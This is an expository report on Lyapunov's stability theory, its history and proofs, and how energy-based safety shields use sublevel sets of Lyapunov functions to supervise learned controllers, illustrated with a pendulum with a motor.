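# Lyapunov's stability theory and the energy-based safety shields built on it

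## What are stability, energy functions and safety shields?

Lyapunov's stability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies whether a moving system stays close to a state of rest after a disturbance. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set it out in 1892. Its best-known method uses a function that resembles energy. If the function never increases while the system moves, the system cannot get far from rest, and mathematicians can show this without solving the equations of motion. Engineers now also use such functions to build safety shields, which are small programs that check the commands of a larger, less predictable program and replace or correct any that could lead to damage.

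### State, input and feedback

Control theory describes a machine by its state, x, a list of numbers sufficient to predict what the machine will do next. For a swinging arm, the state includes both angle and angular velocity, because the arm can pass through the same angle in either direction. The input, u, is the command sent to the machine, such as a motor's torque. The dynamics are the equation for the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u).

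A controller is a rule that chooses the input based on the current state. The input changes the state, and the controller then uses the new state to choose the next input. Engineers call this feedback, and they call the machine and controller together a closed loop.

An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if, for any chosen distance, motions that start near enough to it stay within that distance forever. It is asymptotically stable if those motions also converge to it.

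### A pendulum with a motor

A pendulum with some friction and a small motor at its pivot is enough to show most of the theory. Let θ be its angle from the hanging position and ω its angular speed. The state is the pair (θ, ω), the input is the motor's torque u, and the dynamics are

θ'' = −sin θ − bω + u, with b = 0.1.

The first term is gravity, which pulls the pendulum back towards the bottom, and the second is friction. The units are scaled so that mass, length and gravitational acceleration do not appear in the equation. For a weight on a light rod one metre long, one unit of time is about 0.32 seconds, and u = 1 is the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal.

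With the motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing upright. Hanging is asymptotically stable, because friction brings every small swing to rest there. The upright position is unstable, because the slightest push sends the pendulum away from it.

The energy of the pendulum, in the same units, is

E = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ.

The first part is energy of motion and the rest is energy of height. E is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule and the dynamics:

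dE/dt = ωθ'' + ω sin θ = ω(−sin θ − bω + u) + ω sin θ = −bω² + ωu.

The gravity terms cancel. What remains is a loss to friction, −bω², and the power that the motor puts in or takes out, ωu.

When the motor is off, dE/dt = −0.1ω², which is never positive, so E cannot rise. If the pendulum starts with E at most 0.5, E therefore stays at or below 0.5 forever. Neither part of E can be negative, so each part also stays at or below 0.5. Because 1 − cos θ ≤ 0.5, the angle stays within 60 degrees of the bottom, and because ½ω² ≤ 0.5, the speed stays at or below 1. (The cosine condition also holds around a full turn, at 360 degrees, but the pendulum would have to pass through the forbidden angles to get there.) This short argument gives a permanent bound on the pendulum's motion, but it doesn't predict where the pendulum will be at any given moment.

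The states with E ≤ 0.5 form a sublevel set of E, the set of all states where E is at most some fixed number. With the motor off, this set is also invariant, meaning that no motion that starts inside it ever leaves. A Lyapunov function, usually written V, is a function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere nearby and never increasing along the motion. E is a Lyapunov function for the pendulum without torque.

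A Lyapunov function does not have to be the physical energy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, take a mass on a damped spring, with position x₁ and speed x₂, and require both numbers to stay between −1 and 1. The dynamics are dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂, and the function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Although this function is not the spring's energy, the mixed terms in its rate of change cancel and leave dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest. The sublevel set V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so a motion that starts in the ellipse never leaves the square. Engineers call such a set conservative because it leaves out some states from which the mass would also have stayed in the square. Much of the work in this field aims to make safe sets less conservative.

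Hobbs and colleagues write the same condition as h ≥ 0, with h = 1 − V. A function that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it is called a barrier function. For the pendulum, the barrier function is h = 0.5 − E.

Once the motor runs, whether the energy stays within the bound depends on the choice of u. If u pushes in the direction of motion and is larger than bω, the motor adds energy faster than friction removes it. For example, when the pendulum is at about 33 degrees and moving outwards at speed 0.8, its energy E is 0.48. A torque of 0.5 raises the energy at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.64, or about 0.34 per unit of time. The pendulum passes the limit of 0.5 after 0.06 units, which for the one-metre rod is a fiftieth of a second.

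### Learned controllers

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that gets its numerical settings from training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the program tries actions and receives rewards for the results. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why this does not guarantee safety. During training, the program has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Penalties for unsafe actions help, but the trained program may still choose one. Similarly, a designer can penalise instability at many sampled states during training, but Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that this typically does not guarantee stability at other states.

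Proving that the network itself is safe is very hard in general. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur et al., 2025) points out that deciding asymptotic stability is already NP-hard for a network with a single neuron, which means that no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Repetition makes the problem harder, because a controller acts repeatedly on states that its own earlier outputs helped to produce. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) examines networks only four neurons wide. As the limit on the number of steps is relaxed, the task goes from being solvable in polynomial time to being one that no algorithm can solve in every case.

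These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a tool for checking Lyapunov and barrier functions for systems with a neural controller. But according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact verification is difficult to extend to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the interaction between the network and the machine, especially when the dynamics are nonlinear, as the pendulum's are.

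### What a shield does

A shield is a second, much simpler program between the network and the motor, and it removes the need to prove anything about the network. At each step it reads the state and the network's proposed input. If the input is harmless, the shield passes it on. Otherwise it sends a different one.

The proof then has to cover only the checker and a model of the physics. For the pendulum, the model is one equation and the checker's main job is to compute E and compare it with 0.5. The proof holds for any network. If the network is badly trained, or even replaced with a random number generator, the shield intervenes more often. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety does not become harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the controller.

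The controller that a shield supervises can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system predicts collisions with terrain and has no energy limit, but it has the same place in the control loop as an energy-based shield.

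A checker has to account for where the machine is heading as well as whether it is within its limits now. If the pendulum must stay within 60 degrees and is at 55 degrees, moving outwards at speed 1, its angle is still permitted. But E is about 0.93, and with the motor off the pendulum will swing to roughly 84 degrees. The energy limit rules this state out in advance because E combines position and speed in one number.

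A safety shield can need little computing time while the system runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, shielded a learned controller on a path-following robot. Their decision program took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time between two commands. They did most of the work at design time, when they found the states from which the trusted controller can recover.

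Shields have drawbacks too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from that model. They also advise against a shield where a simple controller could do the job, since the shield adds cost, complexity and more components that can fail.

### Switching and correcting

Shields differ in what they do with a dangerous command. A switching shield discards it and gives control to a backup controller, a simple and trusted program that can keep the system in the safe set. The pendulum's backup can simply turn the motor off, since E then cannot rise. The classic switching design is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to work by Seto and colleagues and by Sha.

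A correcting shield changes the command only as much as safety requires. Suppose the pendulum has reached E = 0.5 with ω = 0.8, and the network outputs a torque of 0.5. A switching shield would apply 0. A correcting shield applies the nearest torque that does not raise the energy. Since dE/dt = ω(u − bω), that torque is bω, or 0.08. The shield would have left any command at or below 0.08 unchanged.

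Both types may contain a backup controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three shields that rely on one. Two choose between the network's command and the backup's. The third uses the backup only to work out which states are recoverable, then applies the admissible input closest to the network's command. A shield's type therefore depends on the command that reaches the motor, not on whether the shield contains a backup.

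It is less clear whether switching or correcting shields give smoother motion. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) associate switching shields with chatter, a rapid alternation between intervening and not intervening, and see gradual correction as a remedy. Jäger and colleagues, who propose a switching design, find chatter in correcting shields, where small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both accounts are plausible. A controller that keeps pushing towards the edge will cause trouble for either type, and how much depends on the design.

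### Names

Researchers use these terms differently. Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" for both types, and list "safety filtering", "active safety", "emergency braking" and "sandboxing" among its other names. Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" just as broadly. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) separate the terms. They write that in robotics, a shield is a filter that minimally modifies or overrides an action, while runtime assurance means switching to a verified controller. Below, "shield" covers both types, "safety filter" means a shield that corrects, and "Simplex" means the switching architecture.

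Programs compute another family of shields from models with finitely many states and rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Koenighofer and colleagues review this family.

This report uses "energy-based shield" to mean a shield whose safe set is a sublevel set of a physical energy or of another Lyapunov function. The pendulum states with E ≤ 0.5 form one such set, and the ellipse around the resting spring is another. "Invariant-energy shield" is not an established term in any of these communities.

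## What did Lyapunov prove in 1892?

Lyapunov proved in 1892 that an equilibrium is stable if it has a Lyapunov function, and energy-based shields rely on this theorem. Scholars had already understood for about 250 years that a system is stable where its energy is lowest, and they had proved it for systems without friction. Lyapunov defined stability exactly and extended the proof to equations that need not describe anything with a physical energy.

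### Stability before Lyapunov

*The historical development of classical stability concepts* (Leine, 2009) begins with Evangelista Torricelli, a disciple of Galileo. In 1644 Torricelli stated as an axiom that two linked weights cannot start to move by themselves unless their common centre of gravity descends. So if it is already as low as it can go, the weights stay where they are.

In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange restated the idea in terms of potential energy, the energy a system has because of its position. He claimed that a system that conserves energy is stable wherever its potential energy is at a minimum. His proof replaced the potential energy with the second-order terms of its Taylor series, the sum of powers that approximates it near the equilibrium. This works for a ball in a bowl with the profile x². For the profile x⁴, the second-order term is zero, so the proof doesn't establish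 stability, even though the bottom of that bowl is also a minimum.

Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet closed the gap in 1846 with an argument that needs only the conservation of energy. Without friction, the pendulum's total energy E never changes. At an angle of 10 degrees, E is at least 1 − cos 10°, or 0.0152, whatever the speed, so a pendulum that starts near the bottom with less energy than that can never reach 10 degrees. The argument holds for any energy-conserving system whose potential energy has a strict minimum at the equilibrium, meaning that it is higher at every other position nearby. This result is called the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem.

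Many stability problems do not reduce to finding a minimum, for instance because friction or an engine changes the energy. Nineteenth-century authors usually linearised the equations for these problems, keeping the terms proportional to the deviation from equilibrium and dropping the higher powers. For the pendulum, this means replacing sin θ with θ. James Clerk Maxwell studied steam-engine governors this way, and Edward Routh and Nikolai Zhukovsky used the same method in their books on stability.

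In the preface to his memoir, Lyapunov objected to judging stability from the linearised equations alone. The memoir appeared in French as *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* (Liapounoff, 1907). He wrote that nothing justifies this simplification in advance, because it substitutes a different problem that may have no connection with the original. Routh and others had tried to improve matters by keeping some higher-order terms. Lyapunov answered that this only describes the motion more accurately over a limited time, while stability concerns all future time. The only rigorous attempt he knew of was by Henri Poincaré, who had treated systems with two variables and a few questions about systems with three. Lyapunov took many of his own ideas from that work. He set out to find when the linearised equations are enough to determine stability, and to supply methods for at least some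 of the cases where they are not.

### How Lyapunov came to the problem

Lyapunov was born in Yaroslavl in 1857, the son of an astronomer, and studied in St Petersburg, where the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev greatly influenced him. In 1882 Chebyshev gave him a problem about rotating liquids. A mass of liquid rotating slowly under its own gravity can keep the shape of an ellipsoid, but at a certain speed the ellipsoids stop being shapes of equilibrium. Chebyshev wanted to know whether new shapes, only slightly different from ellipsoids, then take their place. Chebyshev told Lyapunov that a solution would make him well known "at one stroke", according to *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability* (Hatvani, 2019).

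Lyapunov could not solve it at the time, but his attempts led him to ask whether the known ellipsoids were stable, and he made this the subject of his master's thesis in 1884. According to *Lyapunov, Aleksandr Mikhailovich* (2008), in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, he began to teach mechanics in Kharkov in 1885, published on the stability of mechanical systems from 1888, and defended his memoir in Moscow as a doctoral thesis in 1892. One of the examiners was Zhukovsky, whose book appears in the preface among those that drop the nonlinear terms.

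Lyapunov later returned to Chebyshev's problem and proved that the new shapes exist. His wife died of tuberculosis in Odessa in 1918. He shot himself the same day and died three days later.

The Mathematical Society of Kharkov printed the memoir in Russian in 1892. Édouard Davaux's French translation, which Lyapunov revised, followed in 1907. Princeton University Press reprinted the French text in 1947, and A. T. Fuller's English version, *The general problem of the stability of motion*, came out in 1992.

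### The definition

Lyapunov compares the motion whose stability is in question, called the undisturbed motion, with a disturbed motion of the same system under the same forces that starts from slightly different positions and velocities. He chooses quantities to track, such as a distance or a speed, and writes F₁, …, Fₙ for their values in the undisturbed motion and Q₁, …, Qₙ for their values in the disturbed one.

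Let L₁, …, Lₙ be any positive limits on the deviations, however small. The undisturbed motion is stable with respect to the chosen quantities if there are always positive limits E on the initial perturbations such that every perturbation within those limits gives

|Q₁ − F₁| < L₁, …, |Qₙ − Fₙ| < Lₙ

at all later times. Otherwise the motion is unstable. The order matters here. Someone first names the deviations that are tolerable, and only then does the mathematician have to say how carefully the motion must start.

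Textbooks now call an equilibrium at x = 0 stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0. Here ε replaces Lyapunov's L, and δ replaces his E. Lyapunov came close to this form in an 1897 note, *Sur l'instabilité de l'équilibre*, but there he used ε for the bound on the starting point. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Lyapunov stability* describes the property as continuous dependence of the whole future motion on the starting point.

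Whether a motion is stable can depend on which quantities are used to describe it. Lyapunov's example is a particle on a circular orbit around a centre that attracts it with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Its motion is stable in radius and speed but unstable in rectangular coordinates. An orbit that is 1% larger takes about 1.5% longer to complete, so a particle on it falls steadily behind. After about 34 turns it is on the opposite side of the centre from where it would have been, though its radius and speed have barely changed. An elliptical orbit is unstable even in radius and speed, because both depend on how far along the ellipse the particle is. If the perturbations leave the total energy unchanged, however, the period stays the same and the elliptical motion is stable in rectangular coordinates too, which Lyapunov calls conditional stability.

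Lyapunov treats all cases alike by taking the deviations Q − F as new variables x₁, …, xₙ. The undisturbed motion then becomes the point x = 0, an equilibrium of the new equations. A question about the stability of a planet's motion thus takes the same form as one about a pendulum at rest.

### The first method

Lyapunov sorted all procedures for proving stability into two methods. The first covers those that depend on finding solutions of the equations, usually as infinite series, and the second covers the rest. He proved his main results about linearisation by both methods, although later authors, such as Leine, often use "first method" as another name for linearisation. Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, warn that authors who cite one another instead of the originals have spread errors about the early theory.

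The main tool of the first method is the characteristic number, which measures how fast a function of time decays. The characteristic number of x(t) is the λ₀ for which x(t)e^(λt) tends to zero when λ is below λ₀ and grows without limit when λ is above it. The function e^(−2t) has the characteristic number 2, a nonzero constant has 0, and e^t has −1. Mathematicians now usually reverse the sign and call the result the Lyapunov exponent, so a positive exponent means growth. Hatvani explains how a positive exponent makes motions so sensitive to their starting points that they become unpredictable, which is called chaos.

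When the coefficients of the linearised equations are constant, their solutions consist of exponentials e^(rt), sometimes multiplied by powers of t. The numbers r are the roots of a polynomial, the characteristic equation, and may be complex. The real part of a root determines whether its exponential grows or decays, and the imaginary part makes it oscillate. For such systems Lyapunov proved the following:

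- If every root has a negative real part, the equilibrium of the full nonlinear system is asymptotically stable.
- If at least one root has a positive real part, it is unstable.
- If no root has a positive real part but some have a real part of zero, the linearised equations cannot decide the question.

For the hanging pendulum with friction 0.1, the characteristic equation is r² + 0.1r + 1 = 0, and its roots are −0.05 ± 0.999i. Their real parts are negative, so the hanging position is asymptotically stable, and the amplitude of a small swing halves in about 14 units of time. Around the upright position, the equation is r² + 0.1r − 1 = 0. One of its roots is 0.95, so that position is unstable. In both cases, dropping the nonlinear terms gives the correct conclusion about stability.

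The undecided cases are called critical, and two equations with a single variable are enough to show the difficulty:

x' = −x³ and x' = x³.

After linearisation, x' = −x³ and x' = x³ both become x' = 0, with the single root 0. The first equation has the solution x = x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t), which shrinks to zero, while the second has x = x₀/√(1 − 2x₀²t), which becomes infinite at time 1/(2x₀²). Starting from x₀ = 0.1, the second solution becomes infinite after 50 units of time. The first decays more slowly than an exponential, taking 4,950 units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

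Lyapunov worked out the critical case in which one root is zero and all the others have negative real parts. After a suitable change of variables, and with the other variables set to zero, the equation for the critical variable x usually begins with a term gxᵐ. If m is even, the equilibrium is unstable. If m is odd, it is stable when g is negative and unstable when g is positive. The two cubic equations above are the simplest examples of the odd case.

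Critical cases are common in mechanics. Without friction, the roots come in pairs r and −r, so if one root has a negative real part, another has a positive one. The equilibrium can then be stable only if all the real parts are zero, and in that case linearisation cannot determine whether it is. The textbook procedure of Lyapunov's time could therefore detect instability in a frictionless machine but never prove stability.

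### Functions with a sign

The second method, now usually called the direct method, needs no solutions. It uses a function V of the state, and sometimes also of time, that is continuous and zero at x = 0. By the chain rule, its rate of change along the motion is

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x₁)X₁ + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)Xₙ + ∂V/∂t,

where X₁, …, Xₙ are the right-hand sides of the equations of motion. Everything in this formula is known before anyone solves the equations. The calculation of dE/dt for the pendulum was an instance of it.

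In the memoir, Lyapunov presents his theorems as guided by Dirichlet's proof. In the 1897 note, he adds that a paper by Poincaré on curves defined by differential equations led him to the method.

The theorems depend on what signs V and dV/dt can have near the equilibrium. Lyapunov says that a function has a fixed sign if it never takes both positive and negative values there, and that it is definite if it is also zero only at x = 0. With two variables, x₁² has a fixed sign but is not definite, because it is zero wherever x₁ = 0, even if x₂ is not zero. The sum x₁² + x₂² is positive definite.

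If V depends on time, the definition of "definite" is stricter. V (or −V, if V is negative) must always be at least W, where W is a positive definite function that does not depend on time. Without this requirement the method would give false results. For example, the nonzero solutions of x' = x/4 grow forever, but V = e^(−t)x² is positive whenever x is not zero, and its rate of change, −½e^(−t)x², is never positive. V decreases only because the factor e^(−t) does, even though x is growing. The requirement rules out this V because, at any fixed x, V shrinks to zero over time, so no positive definite W can stay below it.

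Lyapunov's other condition is that V has an "infinitely small upper limit", meaning that keeping x small enough keeps V as small as required at all times. Every continuous V that is zero at the equilibrium and does not depend on time meets this condition. The function sin²(tx) does not, because it reaches 1 at some time for any nonzero x, however small. The condition is useful because it implies that if V stays above some positive number, x must stay at least some minimum distance from zero.

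### Theorem I and its proof

*Theorem I. If there is a definite function V whose rate of change dV/dt has a fixed sign opposite to that of V, or is zero everywhere, then the undisturbed motion is stable.*

To follow the proof, suppose that V is positive definite and does not depend on time, and that dV/dt is never positive as long as every deviation is at most some number H. Write |x| for the largest of |x₁|, …, |xₙ|.

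1. Choose any positive ε smaller than H. The states with |x| = ε form the surface of a small box around the equilibrium. (Modern textbooks usually take a sphere.)
2. Let l be the least value of V on this surface. V is continuous and positive at every point of the surface, so l is greater than zero.
3. V is zero at the equilibrium and continuous, so there is a smaller box, |x| ≤ λ, in which V is less than l. Start the motion there.
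4. V cannot increase, so it stays below l. The motion is continuous and could leave the larger box only by passing through its surface, where V is at least l. It therefore never leaves.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this is stability as Lyapunov defined it, with ε as the limit on the deviations and λ as the limit on the perturbations. If V depends on time, the same steps work with W in place of V in step 2.

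The pendulum with its motor off satisfies the theorem with V = E, because E is positive definite near the bottom and dE/dt = −0.1ω² is never positive. Suppose that both the angle, in radians, and the speed have to stay below 0.5. If either one reaches 0.5, E is at least 1 − cos 0.5, or 0.1224, which is its value when the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 0.5. If both are at most 0.35 at the start, E is at most 0.1219. Because E never increases, a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of the bottom, at a speed of 0.35 or less, never swings beyond 29 degrees.

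The proof shows that the motion stays in a sublevel set. The part of the set V < l that surrounds the equilibrium contains the smaller box and fits inside the larger one. A motion that starts in the smaller box is therefore in this set, and it cannot leave because V would have to rise. Shields use the same step with a level that the designer fixes in advance, such as 0.5 for the pendulum's energy. Lyapunov could make l as small as he liked, because he only had to show that some safe region exists. The designer of a shield wants the highest safe level, so that the machine has room to work.

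The Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem is a special case of Theorem I, in which V is the total energy, measured from its value at the equilibrium, and dV/dt is zero. Lyapunov also covers systems with other conserved quantities in his first remark on Theorem I. If V meets the theorem's conditions only for states in which those quantities have their undisturbed values, the motion is stable at least for perturbations that leave those quantities unchanged.

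### When does the motion also converge?

Theorem I alone would allow the pendulum to swing forever. Lyapunov's second remark adds that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that the motion also returns to it, if V has an infinitely small upper limit and dV/dt is definite with the opposite sign to V.

He proves it by contradiction. Let V be positive definite, and suppose that V stays above some positive number l forever along a motion near the equilibrium. Then |x| stays above some positive λ. Since −dV/dt is positive definite, it is at least some positive l' at all states within the range H that are at least λ from the equilibrium. V therefore falls by at least l' per unit of time. If V starts at V₀, it would become negative after time V₀/l', which is impossible because V is positive definite. So V must fall below every positive number, and it stays there because it never increases.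 By the reasoning of Theorem I, x then tends to zero.

For x' = −x³, the function V = x² changes at the rate −2x⁴. This rate is negative definite, so the remark proves convergence, which linearisation could not do. The remark also applies to the mass on a damped spring from Hobbs and colleagues, because their function decreases at every state except rest.

The remark does not apply to the pendulum with V = E. The rate dE/dt = −0.1ω² is zero whenever ω = 0, including at the top of each swing, where the pendulum pauses away from the bottom. So dE/dt has a fixed sign but is not definite. The proof fails where it needs the number l', because the least rate of energy loss away from the equilibrium is zero. The pendulum does not stay at the top of its swing, since gravity pulls it back at once and friction acts again, but the remark does not use this fact. A later theorem, the invariance principle,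 does use it and proves the pendulum asymptotically stable with E alone.

A different V also works. Adding a small mixed term to the energy gives

V = E + 0.05ω sin θ,

and its rate of change is

dV/dt = −(0.1 − 0.05 cos θ)ω² − 0.005ω sin θ − 0.05 sin²θ.

Near the bottom, V is positive definite and dV/dt is negative definite. At the top of a swing, where ω = 0, the last term of dV/dt is still negative, so V keeps falling. Lyapunov's remark now proves that the pendulum comes to rest. The first method gave the same answer, but V also provides sublevel sets, which the roots of the characteristic equation do not.

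### Instability

Failing to find a suitable V does not prove instability, since one might still exist, so Lyapunov also gave theorems for proving instability directly.

*Theorem II. Let V have an infinitely small upper limit and let dV/dt be definite. If there are states as near to the equilibrium as one likes where V has the same sign as dV/dt, the undisturbed motion is unstable.*

Here V does not have to be definite. Suppose dV/dt is positive definite and the motion starts at a nearby state where V has a positive value V₀. V then increases, so it stays above V₀, which keeps x at least some fixed distance from zero. At those distances dV/dt has a positive minimum l', so V is at least V₀ + l't after time t. But V cannot exceed some fixed number M within the range H, so the motion must leave that range by time (M − V₀)/l'. Starting closer to the equilibrium delays the exit but does not prevent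 it.

The upright pendulum is an example. Let φ be its angle from the upright position, and take V = φω, which is positive when the pendulum is moving away from the top. Then

dV/dt = ω² − 0.1φω + φ sin φ,

which is positive definite near φ = 0. There are states with φω > 0 as near to the top as one likes, so the upright position is unstable. In the 1897 note, Lyapunov uses the general form of this product, each coordinate multiplied by its momentum, for mechanical systems with any finite number of coordinates.

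*Theorem III. Let V be bounded near the equilibrium, and let dV/dt = λV + W, where λ is a positive constant and W has a fixed sign or is zero everywhere. If W is not zero everywhere, let V be able to take the sign of W as near to the equilibrium as one likes. Then the undisturbed motion is unstable.*

The proof is similar, but V now grows exponentially. If W is never negative and V starts at a positive V₀, then V is at least V₀e^(λt), so it passes any bound M by the time (1/λ) ln(M/V₀). For example, the system x₁' = x₁, x₂' = −x₂ with V = x₁² has dV/dt = 2V, so W is zero. This V satisfies the conditions of Theorem III but not those of Theorem II, because dV/dt is zero all along the line x₁ = 0. A motion that starts at x₁ = 0.001 reaches x₁ = 1 after 6.9 units of time, and one that starts at x₁ = 0.0001 takes only 2.3 units longer.

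Lyapunov used Theorem III to complete his second proof that a root of the characteristic equation with a positive real part always means instability. The calculation that normally gives a V for Theorem II may have no solution when two roots add up to zero. In that case, a slightly altered calculation gives a V for Theorem III.

### What Lyapunov left open

The Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem states that a minimum of potential energy is enough for stability, but it left open whether a minimum is also necessary. Lyapunov proved instability in two cases, when the second-order terms of the potential energy show that it has no minimum and when the lowest-order terms show that it has a maximum. Hatvani describes the result more broadly, as covering every case in which the lowest-order terms show that there is no strict minimum. Lyapunov's own summary in the 1897 note lists only those two cases, and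 he ends the note by asking whether a general proof is possible.

A larger gap is that the theorems assume a suitable function V and give no general way to find one. Lyapunov solved this problem for cases where linearisation works. If all the roots have negative real parts, there is always a suitable quadratic V, and its coefficients can be found by solving a system of linear equations. He had methods for only the simplest critical cases, and he wrote in the preface that critical cases vary too much for any general method to cover them all. He dropped a planned fourth chapter on applications to mechanics because the most interesting mechanical problems lead to critical cases that nobody could yet solve. Hatvani wrote in 2019 that there was still no algorithm for finding V, and repeated the mathematician Yevgenii Barbashin's verdict that finding a good one is "a mixture of fortune and art".

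The theorems also promise nothing about the size of the safe region. "Stable" means that some positive limit on the perturbations exists, and that limit may be far too small to be useful. Consider

x' = −x + kx³, with k positive.

The linearised equation is x' = −x for every k, so Lyapunov's theorem shows that zero is always asymptotically stable. But x returns to zero only if it starts with |x| < 1/√k. For k = 1 it must start between −1 and 1, and for k = 10,000 between −0.01 and 0.01. If it starts beyond these limits, |x| grows without bound.

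## What did later mathematicians add to the direct method?

Lyapunov's theorems have two gaps that matter for shields. They do not prove from the energy alone that the pendulum comes to rest, and they do not give the size of the region in which an equilibrium is stable. Mathematicians, most of them Soviet, filled both gaps in the 1950s and also worked out when a Lyapunov function must exist. Later work extended the method to disturbed systems and digital controllers.

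### The invariance principle

The invariance principle covers cases such as the top of the pendulum's swing, where dE/dt is zero for an instant. V may stop falling at some states, as long as the system cannot remain among them. LaSalle (1966), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, gives a general form, which for a sublevel set amounts to the following:

*Suppose that the dynamics x' = f(x) do not depend on time, that the set G where V(x) < c is bounded, and that dV/dt ≤ 0 everywhere in G. Let Z be the states in G where dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside Z. Then every motion that starts in G approaches M.*

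If G consists of separate pieces, the theorem applies to each bounded piece on its own. The proof has three steps.

1. The motion cannot leave G, because V would have to rise to c. V never increases, and it cannot fall forever on a bounded set, so it settles towards some number v.
2. Since the motion stays in a bounded region, there are points that it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. The motion approaches the set of these limit points, and V equals v at all of them because V is continuous.
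3. A second motion that starts at a limit point passes only through limit points, because the first motion keeps coming back near its start and then follows it closely. V is therefore constant along the second motion, so dV/dt is zero there. The limit points thus form an invariant set inside Z, which must lie in M.

For the pendulum with its motor off, V can be E and c can be any value below 2. The states with E < c around the bottom form a bounded piece, and Z contains the states with ω = 0. The pendulum can remain in Z only if θ'' = −sin θ = 0, which within this piece holds only at the bottom. M is therefore the bottom position at rest, and the pendulum converges to it, even when released from rest at 179 degrees.

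The third step fails if the dynamics change with time. LaSalle, in *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, gives the example of a mass on a spring whose friction grows exponentially:

x'' + (2 + e^t)x' + x = 0.

The mass's energy never increases, yet x = 1 + e^(−t) is a solution. The friction becomes so strong that the mass approaches 1 and never returns to 0. The principle still holds for systems that vary periodically.

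Loria and Panteley trace the principle to a 1952 paper by Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii, though textbooks often credit LaSalle alone. The 1952 theorem allows dV/dt to be zero on some set, provided that no motion other than rest stays both in that set and on a single level of V. It proves convergence from every starting state. Krasovskii's 1959 book has a version for periodic systems that also covers time-independent systems and gives a region of attraction. That version is enough for the pendulum. LaSalle published his theorem in 1960 without crediting Barbashin or Krasovskii, and in 1964 he called it "based on ideas of my own". His form is more general, since V does not have to be positive definite and M can be larger than a single point. But it proves only that motions approach M, so stability must be proved separately.

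### How far from rest can the motion start?

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A bounded set where V < c lies inside this region if V is positive and dV/dt is negative everywhere in the set except at the equilibrium. Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz included this result in their 1961 book *Stability by Liapunov's Direct Method*. The invariance principle relaxes the condition on dV/dt to dV/dt ≤ 0, provided that no trajectory in the set other than the equilibrium itself stays forever where dV/dt = 0.

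For x' = −x + kx³, whose safe region Lyapunov's theorem left unknown, V = x² gives

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − kx²).

This is negative as long as 0 < x² < 1/k, so a sublevel set of V covers the whole region of attraction, |x| < 1/√k. For the pendulum, every energy level below 2 gives a set inside the region of attraction. Above 2, the sublevel set is a band that extends over all angles, and the pendulum can go over the top and come to rest one or more full turns away.

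A natural guess is that if V is positive and dV/dt negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the system must return from anywhere. Barbashin and Krasovskii showed that this is false, with an example that Loria and Panteley reproduce:

x' = −2x/(1 + x²)² + 2y, y' = −2(x + y)/(1 + x²)²,

V = y² + x²/(1 + x²).

The mixed terms cancel, leaving dV/dt = −4x²/(1 + x²)⁴ − 4y²/(1 + x²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But a motion that starts at x = 1, y = 3 never returns to the origin. It stays above the curve y = 2 + 1/(1 + x²), because every motion that meets this curve at x ≥ 1 crosses it upwards. So y stays above 2, and x keeps growing by at least 3.5 per unit of time.

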